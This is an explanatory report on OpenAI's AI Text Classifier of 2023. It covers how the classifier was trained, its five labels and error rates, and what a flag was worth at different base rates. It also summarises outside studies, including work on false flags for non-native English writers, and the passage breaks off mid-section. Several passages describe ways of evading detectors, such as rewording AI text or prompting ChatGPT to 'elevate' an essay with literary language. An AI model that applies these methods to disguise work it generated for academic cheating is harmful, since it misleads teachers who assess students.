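# OpenAI's AI Text Classifier: its release and withdrawal in 2023

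## The classifier OpenAI released in January 2023

The AI Text Classifier was a free web tool for judging whether a person or an AI had written a passage of text. OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 31 January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy". Such programs are usually called detectors. They examine only the text itself, and estimate from patterns in its words whether it came from a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

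OpenAI published poor test results with the tool. In the company's own test, the classifier caught about a quarter of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged about one in eleven human-written texts. OpenAI still said such tools could help with problems such as cheating, and much of the press introduced the classifier to teachers as a way to detect it. Whether this was overclaiming depends on what the error rates meant in a classroom and how much of that OpenAI explained.

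### Schools, ChatGPT and an earlier detector

ChatGPT was two months old when OpenAI released the classifier. New York City, Los Angeles and other large American school districts had begun to block ChatGPT by the start of the new term, O'Brien and Gecker reported for the Associated Press in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (2023). Sciences Po, a university in Paris, had banned it the week before the release. Other detectors were already in use. Edward Tian, a Princeton student, had built one called GPTZero in early January, and The Star's *OpenAI launches new tool to deter cheating on its own platform* (2023) described OpenAI as "late to the game". Four days before the release, Klein (2023) warned in *Can Digital Tools Detect ChatGPT-Inspired Cheating?*, an article in the trade paper *Education Week*, that detectors make mistakes and that teachers would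 need training to cope with them.

OpenAI announced the tool in a post titled *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), credited to Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Lama Ahmad, Scott Aaronson and Jan Leike. Leike led the company's alignment team, which worked to make its systems safer. Ahmad was a policy researcher at OpenAI, and Aaronson was a theoretical computer scientist. They gave three examples of false claims of human authorship that good classifiers might help counter: automated misinformation campaigns, academic dishonesty, and chatbots posing as people.

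OpenAI had already studied detection in 2019, when it released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, partly out of concern about misuse. In August of that year it wrote that a detector in real use would need to catch a significant fraction of machine text "with very few false positives", and would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Existing methods had accuracies in the low to mid 90s, in percent.

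The GPT-2 output detector followed in November 2019. OpenAI built it by further training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish the output of the largest GPT-2 model from WebText, the human writing GPT-2 was trained on. The detector identified about 95% of the GPT-2 text. OpenAI judged this too low to use the detector alone, and recommended combining it with human judgment, public education and metadata (information about a text other than its words, such as which account posted it). OpenAI also observed that larger models' output was harder to classify, and expected detection to become more difficult as models grew.

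By 2023, OpenAI had already publicly set a demanding standard for detectors in use and predicted that it would become harder to meet.

### How the classifier was made

The new tool was also a language model with extra training, this time on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by a machine. OpenAI took writing it believed to be human and split each piece into a prompt and a response. It then gave the prompt to a range of language models, its own and other organisations', and collected their responses. Without such pairs, a classifier can succeed on its training data by learning differences in topic, for example that the machine texts are more often about travel.

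The human-written half of the training data came from Wikipedia, WebText and a set of example answers that people had written to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* reported these sources from details that OpenAI gave about the classifier. Homework is an obvious omission from the list, and OpenAI conceded that the material might not represent all the kinds of text that people write.

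Nobody could say what the classifier had learned from the pairs. "We don't fundamentally know what kind of pattern it pays attention to," Leike told O'Brien and Gecker. A flag therefore came with no reasons that a student could answer or a teacher could check.

The classifier required an OpenAI account and at least 1,000 characters of text, roughly 150 to 250 words. Axios' *OpenAI releases tool to detect machine-written text* (2023) wrongly gave the minimum as 1,000 words. The tool returned one of five verdicts. In a passage that a user copied into *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text!*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, the company said it was offering these verdicts rather than estimated probabilities and did not plan to release the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. It acknowledged that people could still use the web page to practise evading the classifier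 by rewriting a text until the verdict changed.

### Five labels and their thresholds

The classifier gave each text a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI set four thresholds, the scores above which a text got a different label. Only a text that scored above 0.98 was labeled "likely AI-generated". OpenAI reported how often human and AI texts received each label in what it called a challenge set, a deliberately hard collection of English texts. The table uses the figures that The Decoder published. For each label, the last column divides the share of AI texts that received it by the share of human texts that did.

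| Label | Score | Human texts | AI texts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely AI-generated | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Unlikely AI-generated | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Unclear if it is AI-generated | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% | 0.7 |
| Possibly AI-generated | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% | 1.3 |
| Likely AI-generated | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 2.9 |

The bottom row shows the two rates that OpenAI reported in its launch post. The detection rate, the share of AI-written texts that a detector flags, was 26%. The false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that it flags, was 9%. Both rates depend on the threshold. If OpenAI had also counted "possibly" as a flag, the classifier would have flagged 54% of the AI-written texts and 30% of the human-written ones. With a threshold above 0.98, the classifier would have flagged fewer human-written texts but missed more AI-written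 ones.

The classifier also gave high scores to human writing. Four fifths of the human texts in the challenge set scored above 0.45, and nearly a third scored above 0.9. The label "likely" required a score above 0.98, but such a score did not mean 98% certainty. OpenAI warned in general terms that classifiers of this type are poorly calibrated on texts unlike their training data, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right.

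### Two test sets, two very different results

Because the error rates shift with the threshold, researchers often use a measure that doesn't depend on it, called the "area under the curve" (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written text. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

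On its validation set the classifier had an AUC of 0.97, which is excellent. On the challenge set it had 0.66. The GPT-2 output detector scored 0.95 and 0.43 on the same two sets. (The five labels give a rough check on the 0.66. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at each threshold, and joining the points with straight lines, yields an area of 0.64.)

The classifier probably did better on the validation set than on the challenge set because the validation texts were more like its training data. Developers normally hold back validation texts from the same pool that supplies the training data, so the classifier would have been trained on thousands of similar texts from the same sources and generating models. A challenge set lacks this similarity, and cues that worked on Wikipedia articles may be absent or misleading elsewhere. OpenAI's launch post described the challenge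 set only as "English texts", so how much each difference contributed remains uncertain. The strength of the models that generated the AI texts was probably one factor, since OpenAI found that the classifier did worse as the generating model got larger.

The older detector's results support the same conclusion. OpenAI had trained it only on GPT-2 output, yet it scored 0.95 on the validation set, which suggests that much of the machine text there was fairly easy to spot. On the challenge set it scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Given one human text and one machine text, it ranked the human text as more machine-like more often than not.

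OpenAI deserves some credit for putting the figures from the harder test near the top of its announcement, even though it had a more favorable number available.

### What a flag was worth

A teacher wants to know how likely it is that a flagged essay came from an AI. That depends not only on the 26% and 9% figures but also on the base rate, which is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts being checked.

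Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through the classifier, that an AI wrote 100 of them, and that the challenge-set rates hold. The "likely" label falls on 26 of the 100 AI essays. It also falls on 9% of the 900 human essays, which is 81. Of the 107 flagged essays, then, 26 are AI-written, or 24%. Three out of four flags land on a student who did the work, and 74 of the 100 AI essays escape the label. If AI had written half the essays, the same classifier would flag 130 AI essays and 45 human ones, and 74% of its flags would be right. In general, with b for the base rate:

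share of flags that are right = 0.26b / (0.26b + 0.09(1 − b))

Before the test, the odds that a given essay in the first school is AI-written are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Among flagged essays, they are 26 to 81, or about 1 to 3. A flag multiplies the odds by 0.26/0.09, or about 2.9, whatever the base rate. This is weak evidence, which would strengthen a suspicion that a teacher already had good reason to hold but would not justify one by itself.

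The other labels provided even less evidence of authorship. "Possibly AI-generated" multiplied the odds of AI authorship by 1.3. A teacher at the first school who followed up every "possibly" and "likely" result would question 324 students, of whom 270 had written their own essays. "Unlikely" and "unclear" had almost the same effect on the odds. "Very unlikely" lowered the chance of AI authorship from 10% to about 4%, but few human writers received that label.

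Six weeks after the launch, Tarran (2023) published this kind of calculation for the Royal Statistical Society in *OpenAI's text classifier won't calm fears about AI-written homework*, using base rates from surveys of students. In a Stanford poll, 5% of respondents had handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. At that rate, 13% of flags would be right. The share who had used ChatGPT in any way for final assignments or exams was 17%, which would make 37% of flags right. Tarran also calculated that AI would have to have written at least 58% of the essays for a flag to be right 80% of the time, which is near the bottom of what judges in surveys have taken "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean.

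Tarran reports that the statistician Robert Matthews objected to the whole procedure. A survey figure describes a population, he argued, and judging one student by it is like finding someone guilty because they live in an area known for gangs. The proper starting point is the chance that this student used ChatGPT for this assignment. Matthews is right about individual cases, but his correction does not solve the classifier's problem, because a teacher must already be fairly sure that the student used ChatGPT for the test result to settle anything.

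With a 2019-style detector, by contrast, about 99% of flags in the first school would have been correct, assuming OpenAI's 99.9% figure applies to both human and AI texts.

### Claims and disclosures

OpenAI made few claims for the classifier, the boldest being that it was "significantly more reliable" than the old detector on text from newer AI systems. The AUC figures support this, at 0.66 for the new classifier and 0.43 for the old one. But the old detector was three years old and did worse than chance on the same texts, so outperforming it does not show that the classifier was reliable. OpenAI also acknowledged that the classifier was "not fully reliable."

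OpenAI's statement about false positives is harder to defend. It said it had set the threshold "to keep the false positive rate low", so that the web tool called a text likely AI-written only when the classifier's confidence was very high, but the false positive rate it published was 9%. In a class of thirty students who all wrote their own essays, that would mean two or three flags on average. It is also far from the "very few false positives" of 2019. Arguably, the challenge set was hard by design and ordinary prose would fare better. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, a 2023 benchmark, found no "likely" labels among human-written computer science abstracts. OpenAI had not measured whether student essays resembled the abstracts or the challenge set.

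Against these claims stand the disclosures, which were unusually frank for a product launch. OpenAI called it impossible to detect all AI-written text reliably and listed six limitations:

- The classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and sometimes wrong on longer ones.
- It sometimes labelled human writing as AI-written with confidence.
- It did significantly worse in languages other than English and was unreliable on computer code.
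- It could not judge very predictable text. A list of the first 1,000 prime numbers is the same whoever writes it.
- People could edit AI text to evade it, and OpenAI did not know whether detectors would keep any advantage in the long run.
- On texts very different from its training data it was sometimes extremely confident and wrong.

Above the list, OpenAI wrote that the tool "should not be used as a primary decision-making tool", only as a complement to other methods. Tangermann noted in *We Tested OpenAI's New AI-Detector and Uhhhhh* that the tool's own page carried a similar warning, and that OpenAI admitted there that it had not thoroughly assessed the classifier on text written jointly by people and AI. That is a large exception, because many students use a chatbot to write a first draft or polish a final one.

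The launch post omitted the most important caveat for schools, which was that OpenAI had not evaluated the classifier on student essays. The company had also not evaluated it on disinformation campaigns or chat transcripts. These untested uses correspond closely to the three reasons the post gives for having classifiers. OpenAI disclosed the lack of testing elsewhere, and The Decoder reported it, but it appears in neither the post's list of six limitations nor its section on educators. In the post, OpenAI did say that the classifier made mistakes, and it reported error rates on an unspecified set of English texts.

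The post also gave no example of how to calculate the chance that a flagged text was written by AI. Readers could work this out from the true-positive and false-positive rates OpenAI published, but only if they knew how and could guess what share of the texts being checked were written by AI. Most people who see "9% false positives" will assume that a flag is right about 91% of the time.

### How the tool reached teachers

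Journalists generally reported that the classifier was fallible, but were less consistent in reporting how often it erred. O'Brien and Gecker opened by describing a tool "that can help teachers detect" who wrote the homework, and quoted Leike's warning against relying on it alone, but gave neither error rate. Axios also omitted both rates, though it included a caution from Leike and described the tool as a help for "educators and others". Reuters put the caveat in its headline, *ChatGPT owner launches 'imperfect' tool to detect AI-generated text* (2023). Semafor's *ChatGPT's creator releases new tool to detect if something was written by* gave both rates and added that the classifier had correctly judged the story itself "very unlikely" to be AI-generated.

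Some material further from the launch left out OpenAI's caveats. The World Economic Forum titled a video *This Tool Can Identify Text Written By ChatGPT*, though OpenAI had called this impossible to do reliably. The video's description lists the possible verdicts but omits "unclear", the most common one in OpenAI's own test. The blog Free Technology for Teachers wrote in *The Makers of ChatGPT Have Launched a Tool to Detect Text* that the classifier "will detect" whether ChatGPT or a similar tool had written a passage.

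Colorado State University's *Tools You Can Use Right Now* told instructors about the classifier's 26% detection rate and 9% false positive rate. It called the low detection rate "frightening" for a company examining its own model's output, and advised instructors to use a result only to start a conversation with the student. But on the day of the launch, Devin Page, a technology specialist for a Maryland school district, had already told O'Brien and Gecker that districts like his would eventually unblock ChatGPT, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place.

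## What outside tests found before the withdrawal

OpenAI had not evaluated the classifier on student essays, and within weeks of the launch other researchers began testing it on their own samples. At least six studies tested it while it was online, using material that ranged from coursework to answers on a programming forum. Nobody can repeat those studies now because OpenAI has shut the classifier down. *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), which compared detectors on computer code, left it out for the same reason.

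### Fifty-four documents of known origin

*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 detectors on 54 documents of known origin. Nine academics supplied six documents each. They wrote two of the six themselves, one in English, at about the level of an undergraduate in their field, and one in another language, which a program then translated into English. None of this writing had ever been online, so it could not have been in any language model's training data. Two more documents were unedited ChatGPT output, and the last two were ChatGPT text that a person or a program had reworded.

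The classifier got 29 of the 54 texts right, or 54%, and tied for eighth place. Only the most definite verdicts counted as right in this strict tally, "very unlikely AI-generated" for a human text and "likely AI-generated" for an AI text. Weber-Wulff and colleagues also examined how often a teacher would have accused someone, assuming that the teacher would act on "possibly" as well as "likely". On that assumption, the classifier flagged none of the 18 human-written texts and missed 16 of the 36 that ChatGPT had written or drafted.

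The study scored the detectors in three ways, two of which gave partial credit, so comparing the scores shows which labels the classifier gave. It labelled ten of the 16 missed texts "unclear" and only six "unlikely" or "very unlikely". It labelled 17 of the 18 human texts "very unlikely", a label that only 5% of the human texts in OpenAI's challenge set had received. Length may explain part of the difference, because the academics' own texts ran to about 10,000 characters, ten times the classifier's minimum.

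OpenAI's GPT-2 output detector from 2019 scored 72% on the same documents, higher than the new classifier, which OpenAI had presented as more reliable. Much of the gap comes from the strict scoring, which gave no credit for the answer "possibly". The new classifier often gave that answer, while the older detector nearly always gave an extreme score. If every verdict on the correct side counts, the older detector got 40 documents right and the new classifier 38. The older detector also flagged two human texts.

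Other tests favored the newer tool. In *To ChatGPT, or not to ChatGPT*, Pegoraro, Kumari and colleagues (2023) tested many detectors on human and ChatGPT answers to questions about medicine, finance and general topics. The classifier caught 32% of the ChatGPT answers, compared with 7% for a GPT-2 detection method that OpenAI had published in 2019. This broadly supports OpenAI's comparison of its two tools, though neither result shows that the newer one was reliable.

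### What so small a sample can show

Finding no false flags among 18 human texts is compatible with any false positive rate up to about 15%, which would mean four or five wrongly flagged students in a class of thirty. If a detector's false positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of the 18 texts is (1 − p)^18. That chance is 18% when p is 9%, and it drops to 5%, the usual statistical cutoff, only when p reaches about 15%.

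The sample is large enough to rule out a rate as high as the one on OpenAI's challenge set, where the classifier labeled 30% of the human texts "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated. At that rate, the chance of no flags among 18 texts would be less than 0.2%, so these documents were easier for the classifier than the challenge set. Student essays may not be as easy, since all 18 texts came from nine academics.

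The academics made two batches of unaltered ChatGPT text in the same way, but with different prompts. The classifier labeled 2 of 9 texts "likely AI-generated" in one batch and 7 of 9 in the other. This difference could be due to chance. If the nine texts with that label had been split between the batches at random, a gap at least this wide would appear about 6% of the time, and the study tested 14 detectors, so one such gap is not very surprising. Including texts labeled "possibly AI-generated" narrows the gap to 5 against 8.

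Weber-Wulff and colleagues suspected a mistake of their own, so they checked their records and uploaded some of the documents again. They got different values for the same texts and concluded that the tools were inconsistent. They did not investigate this systematically, so how often the classifier's results changed remains unknown. Even an occasional change matters in a misconduct case, because a student could be accused over an essay that would have passed if it had been uploaded on another day. OpenAI did not include this inconsistency in its list of six limitations.

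### Answers from real courses

A much larger test used the kind of writing that OpenAI had left out. For *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked teaching staff at New York University Abu Dhabi for ten questions from each course and three randomly chosen student answers to each question. They had ChatGPT answer every question three times. They excluded 40 questions whose answers consisted entirely of equations, which left 280 questions with 840 answers from students and 840 from ChatGPT.

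The classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the student answers and missed 49% of ChatGPT's. GPTZero missed fewer of ChatGPT's answers (32%) but flagged 18% of the students'. Both tools detected far fewer of the ChatGPT answers once these had been reworded.

The 5% false positive rate is not directly comparable with the 9% that OpenAI published. OpenAI's figure covers only "likely" verdicts, while Ibrahim and colleagues also counted "possibly" as a flag. They treated "unclear" as a human verdict, on the principle that a student is innocent until proven otherwise. Under their rule, the classifier had a false positive rate of 30% and a detection rate of 54% on OpenAI's own challenge set. It caught about half of the AI text in both tests, but flagged human writing only a sixth as often in the Abu Dhabi answers.

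A "possibly" or "likely" verdict multiplied the odds of AI authorship by about ten on the Abu Dhabi answers, compared with 1.8 on the challenge set. At the Abu Dhabi rates, in a school where AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the classifier would correctly flag 51 and wrongly flag 45, so 53% of its flags would be right. That is more than twice the 24% that follows from OpenAI's published rates, but nearly half of the flagged students would still have written their own essays.

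### Research abstracts and the "unclear" verdict

How "unclear" results are treated matters most in *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, the benchmark built from abstracts of research papers in computer science, physics, and the humanities and social sciences. For each field and each way of using ChatGPT, the researchers gave the classifier 300 human-written abstracts and 300 matching ones from ChatGPT. They took the human-written computer science and physics abstracts from 2019 or earlier, before GPT-3 existed, to be sure that people had written them.

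In one outside test, the classifier was scored as right about only 51% of human-written computer science abstracts. The researchers counted every "unclear" verdict as an error, and 45% of these abstracts came back "unclear". Only 4% came back "possibly AI-generated". Fewer human-written abstracts came back "unclear" in physics (28%) and in the humanities and social sciences (14%). A teacher who ignored "unclear" verdicts would have wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of human-written abstracts, depending on the field, and caught 63% to 81% of those ChatGPT wrote from the title alone.

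The benchmark also covered text written jointly by people and AI, which OpenAI said it had not thoroughly assessed. In one version, ChatGPT wrote the second half of a real abstract after being given the first, and only the new half was run through the classifier. It flagged 64% of these in computer science but about a quarter in the other two fields. Half an abstract is short, and the researchers noticed that shorter inputs were more likely to produce a wrong or "unclear" verdict.

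In another version, ChatGPT polished abstracts that people had written. The classifier flagged 4% to 6% of the results and called more than half "unclear". Whether a detector should flag such text depends on what a school forbids. The classifier missed nearly every case if the school forbids any use of a chatbot, but it was right not to flag most of the abstracts it left unflagged if the school forbids only having a chatbot do the work.

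### Two tests with many false flags

Two of the studies found high false positive rates, for different reasons. *Evaluating AIGC Detectors on Code Content* (2023) tested six detectors on large collections of paired texts. Three of the collections were in ordinary prose: Wikipedia passages that ChatGPT had polished, answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and descriptions of what a piece of code does. OpenAI's classifier had false positive rates of 61%, 63% and 82% on these collections, respectively.

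The false positives were largely due to the threshold. The researchers counted any score above 0.5 as a flag, which included most of the range that OpenAI called "unclear". On the code descriptions, the classifier had an 82% false positive rate but an AUC of 1.00, so a higher threshold would have separated the human texts from ChatGPT's almost perfectly.

No threshold would have done the same for the Wikipedia passages. The AUC there was 0.62, probably because a polished passage stays close to the original. On three collections of computer code, the AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, close to guessing, which supports OpenAI's warning about code.

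The threshold cannot explain the other case, because Elkhatat, Elsaid and Almeer used OpenAI's labels unchanged in *Evaluating the efficacy of AI content detection tools* (2023). They had ChatGPT write 30 paragraphs about industrial cooling towers, half with GPT-3.5 and half with the newer GPT-4. For comparison, they used the introductions to five lab reports that chemical engineering students had submitted in 2018. The classifier flagged 28 of the 30 AI paragraphs and called the other two "unclear". It also flagged all five student texts, four of them as "likely AI-generated".

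Five texts is a small sample, but five false positives out of five are unlikely to be chance. Even with a false positive rate of 30%, that would happen only about once in 400 tries. Something about these texts triggered the false positives. Introductions to lab reports tend to be formulaic, and these may also have been short, since the prompt for the AI paragraphs asked for around 100 words, which would normally fall below the classifier's 1,000-character minimum. The low average false positive rate in Abu Dhabi would not have protected a class in which everyone had written this kind of introduction.

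### The results under one rule

For every test that reported OpenAI's labels, the table counts "possibly" and "likely" as flags and does not count any other label, including "unclear". It leaves out text that someone reworded, completed or polished.

| Test | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's challenge set | 30% | 46% |
| Weber-Wulff and colleagues | 0% (0 of 18) | 28% (5 of 18) |
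| Ibrahim and colleagues | 5% | 49% |
| *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, computer science | 4% | 19% |
| The same, physics | 2% | 30% |
| The same, humanities and social sciences | 2% | 37% |
| Elkhatat and colleagues | 100% (5 of 5) | 7% (2 of 30) |

Applying a common rule to the studies removes much of their apparent disagreement, but not all of it. The results also depended on the length of the text, the model that generated it, and the kind of text, as the differences between academic fields show. Elkhatat and colleagues found that the classifier labeled all 15 GPT-3.5 paragraphs "likely AI-generated" but only 3 of the 15 from GPT-4, which OpenAI released six weeks after the classifier. It labeled most of the other GPT-4 paragraphs "possibly" AI-generated. This fits OpenAI's finding that larger models' output was harder to recognize.

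Except on the lab reports, the classifier did better in outside tests than on OpenAI's challenge set, where it had a detection rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. Pegoraro and colleagues came closest to those figures, with a detection rate of 32% and a false positive rate of 8%, though they did not specify which labels they counted as a flag. They built their test from the human and ChatGPT answers that resembled each other most and least, so part of it was deliberately hard, like the challenge set.

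With OpenAI's own labels, missed AI text was a larger measured failure than false flags in every study except the one with five lab reports. Weber-Wulff and colleagues considered it preferable in education for detectors to err toward calling text human, because a false flag harms an honest student. But a lower rate of false flags does not always mean far fewer of them, because human essays can far outnumber AI ones. In the school with 100 AI essays among 1,000, the rates from Abu Dhabi would produce 49 missed AI essays and 45 false flags.

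## Human writing flagged as AI, and the case of non-native English writers

The five flagged lab reports were one sign that detectors make more mistakes with some groups of writers than with others. In April 2023, while the classifier was still online, researchers at Stanford University published the best-known evidence that the difference is large.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, on two sets of essays. The first set was 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. They came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The second was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the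 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

Because of that overlap, a second detector's confirmation gives a teacher much less additional evidence than it seems to. If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have flagged at most about three TOEFL essays (0.61 to the seventh power is 3%). The actual number was six times that, so the detectors were probably reacting to the same features of the writing.

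### The "OpenAI" detector in the study

One of the seven detectors appears in the study only as "OpenAI". This was the GPT-2 output detector, OpenAI's tool from 2019, and not the AI Text Classifier, although the classifier was available on 15 March 2023, when the researchers used the detectors. The address in their methods section belongs to a demonstration page for the GPT-2 detector on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

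According to Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software and an AI detector to schools and universities, every TOEFL essay in the study was under 150 words. OpenAI's classifier required at least 1,000 characters, so most of the essays would have been too short for it.

The journal *Patterns* published a peer-reviewed version of the study, as an opinion paper, on 10 July 2023, according to Scimex's *GPT detectors can be biased against non-native English writers*. OpenAI withdrew the classifier ten days later, and the closeness of the dates makes the confusion easier. The average for the TOEFL essays barely changed in the published version, where it was 61.3%, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'*.

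The 61% therefore does not measure the withdrawn classifier. OpenAI published a 9% false positive rate for the classifier but did not break it down by type of writer, so it does not show how often non-native writers were flagged. The company's list of six limitations covered text in other languages but not English written by non-native speakers. The closest evidence is the classifier's 5% false positive rate on coursework from Abu Dhabi, where many of the students presumably learned English as a second language. This suggests that the classifier did not flag most non-native writing, but it cannot show whether those students were flagged more often than native speakers.

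### How plain writing comes to look like AI

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. As it reads, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the words that the writer actually used:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(word i | words 1 to i − 1) )

N is the number of words, and P is the probability of each word given the words before it. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model gives the four words of "it was very cold" probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The perplexity is 2.8, roughly as if the model were choosing among three equally likely words each time. If the writer uses "perishing" instead of "cold", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11.

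Language models write by choosing likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and many detectors take low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people with a limited English vocabulary also rely on common words. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. Liang and colleagues also examined 1,574 papers accepted by a machine learning conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even after the researchers allowed for review scores, though the statistical evidence was modest.

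To test the explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT change the vocabulary of the essays. When it made the wording of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, their perplexity rose and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays to resemble a non-native speaker's, their perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

The first result is more convincing. ChatGPT had rewritten part of every text, so some flags on the simplified American essays may have been correct detections of ChatGPT's wording. This cannot explain the TOEFL result, because those essays contained more machine-written text than before but were flagged far less often. (The rewriting does mean that the 12% is not strictly a false positive rate.) Liang and colleagues pointed out the paradox that non-native writers may need an AI's help to avoid being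 accused of using AI.

Such help can also backfire. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) reported in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* that detectors marked 75% to 85% of letters to a dermatology journal as AI-generated after an AI had polished them for readability, whatever the writers' language background. The effect probably depends on the instruction, since asking for richer vocabulary moves a text away from a model's usual style, while asking for readability may move it closer.

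People who want to cheat can use the same weakness. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays and then asked it to "elevate" them with literary language. The detection rate, which had been as high as 100%, fell to at most 13%. A detector that depends on perplexity can thus flag an honest student's essay because of its limited vocabulary and miss an AI-written essay revised with one extra prompt.

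Human prose can have low perplexity for reasons other than simple vocabulary. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch said that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. This could explain why a detector flagged a passage from the science blogger Janelle Shane's 2019 book as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

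### Short essays and Turnitin's reply

The size of the gap that Liang and colleagues measured may partly reflect their choice of essays. The two groups of writers differed in age, country and task as well as in native language, and all the non-native essays came from one Chinese forum. The researchers called their samples relatively small and noted that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, an old model by then.

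Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, objected to the length of the essays. In August 2023 its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, had said that the detector should not have this bias because its training data included writing by multilingual students, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). That October the company published its own test. It used up to 2,000 texts in each of four groups, short and long texts by native and non-native writers, with short and long divided at 300 words.

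Among the longer texts, Turnitin found no statistically significant difference between the false positive rates for native and non-native writers, and both rates were slightly above its target of 1%. Among texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap between the two groups was larger and both rates were significantly above the target. Turnitin concluded that its product was not biased because its detector does not score documents that short.

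The finding about length is plausible, since a longer text gives a detector more evidence. But it also confirms a gap in short texts, despite the multilingual training data. The result for longer texts does not rule out a modest bias either. With 2,000 texts in each group and rates near 1%, a gap of less than about 0.6 percentage points would not be statistically significant, so one group's rate could have been 50% higher than the other's. Most of the non-native texts were short school-level tasks, because Turnitin had no comparable public collection of full-length university work. Turnitin also declined to make its detector available for testing when Davalos and Yin (2024) investigated such tools for *Bloomberg Businessweek* in *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*.

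### Learners of Czech

Grammatical mistakes complicate the perplexity explanation. A language model assigns low probability to a misspelling or a wrong word ending, so these errors raise a text's perplexity, while a limited vocabulary lowers it. Whether a learner's text is more or less predictable than a native speaker's depends on which effect is stronger.

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared 450 essays by learners of Czech with 450 of similar length by native schoolchildren. The learners' essays had higher perplexity, about 32 against 24. The researchers attribute this to the many different endings Czech words take, which give learners more chances to make mistakes that raise perplexity. When they ran the English essays from the Stanford study through the same model, the result was the opposite, about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American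 ones.

They then tested three detectors: a simple one based on word frequencies, one built on a Czech language model, and the commercial product Plagramme. The table gives the share of human-written texts that each one flagged. The figures for the Czech language model come from the version the researchers trained with random noise added to the texts.

| Detector | Texts | Non-native writers | Native writers |
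|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | Czech, main sample | 9% | 6% |
| Word frequencies | Czech, advanced writers | 24% | 24% |
| Czech language model | Czech, main sample | 33% | 38% |
| Czech language model | Czech, advanced writers | 76% | 66% |
| Plagramme | Czech, main sample | 2% | 1% |
| Plagramme | Czech, advanced writers | 0% | 3% |
| Plagramme | English essays from the Stanford study | 23% | 0% |

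None of the detectors consistently flagged non-native writers of Czech more often than native writers. The samples of advanced writers had only 29 texts each, so even the ten-point gap in the fourth row could be due to chance. The researchers' own two detectors flagged advanced writers, both native and non-native, much more often than other writers, which suggests that writing correct, formal prose raised the risk of being flagged more than being a non-native writer did. The word-frequency detector also flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021.

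The noise was there because, without it, the Czech language model seemed to favour native writers, flagging 28% of their essays and 48% of the learners'. The cause was an invisible formatting character, the non-breaking space, which appeared only in the native schoolchildren's files. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the detector flagged 58% of the native essays. Hidden formatting differences like this can distort any comparison between two collections of essays, including the one from Stanford.

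Al Ali and colleagues conclude that bias depends on the language and that detectors have improved since 2023. In the last row of the table, Plagramme flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. This supports the second point, since even the best detector in the Stanford study had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but it also shows that a large gap remains in English. Plagramme's scores on these essays had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else must be producing the gap. It could be the learners' English or the conventions of an exam essay.

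### The same manuscript before and after editing

Comparing two versions of one document avoids that uncertainty, because the author and the content stay the same. For *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim obtained 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, from a firm that employs native speakers to edit them. One of the three works there. They ran each original and its edited version through 13 publicly available detectors and counted any score above 0.5 as a flag.

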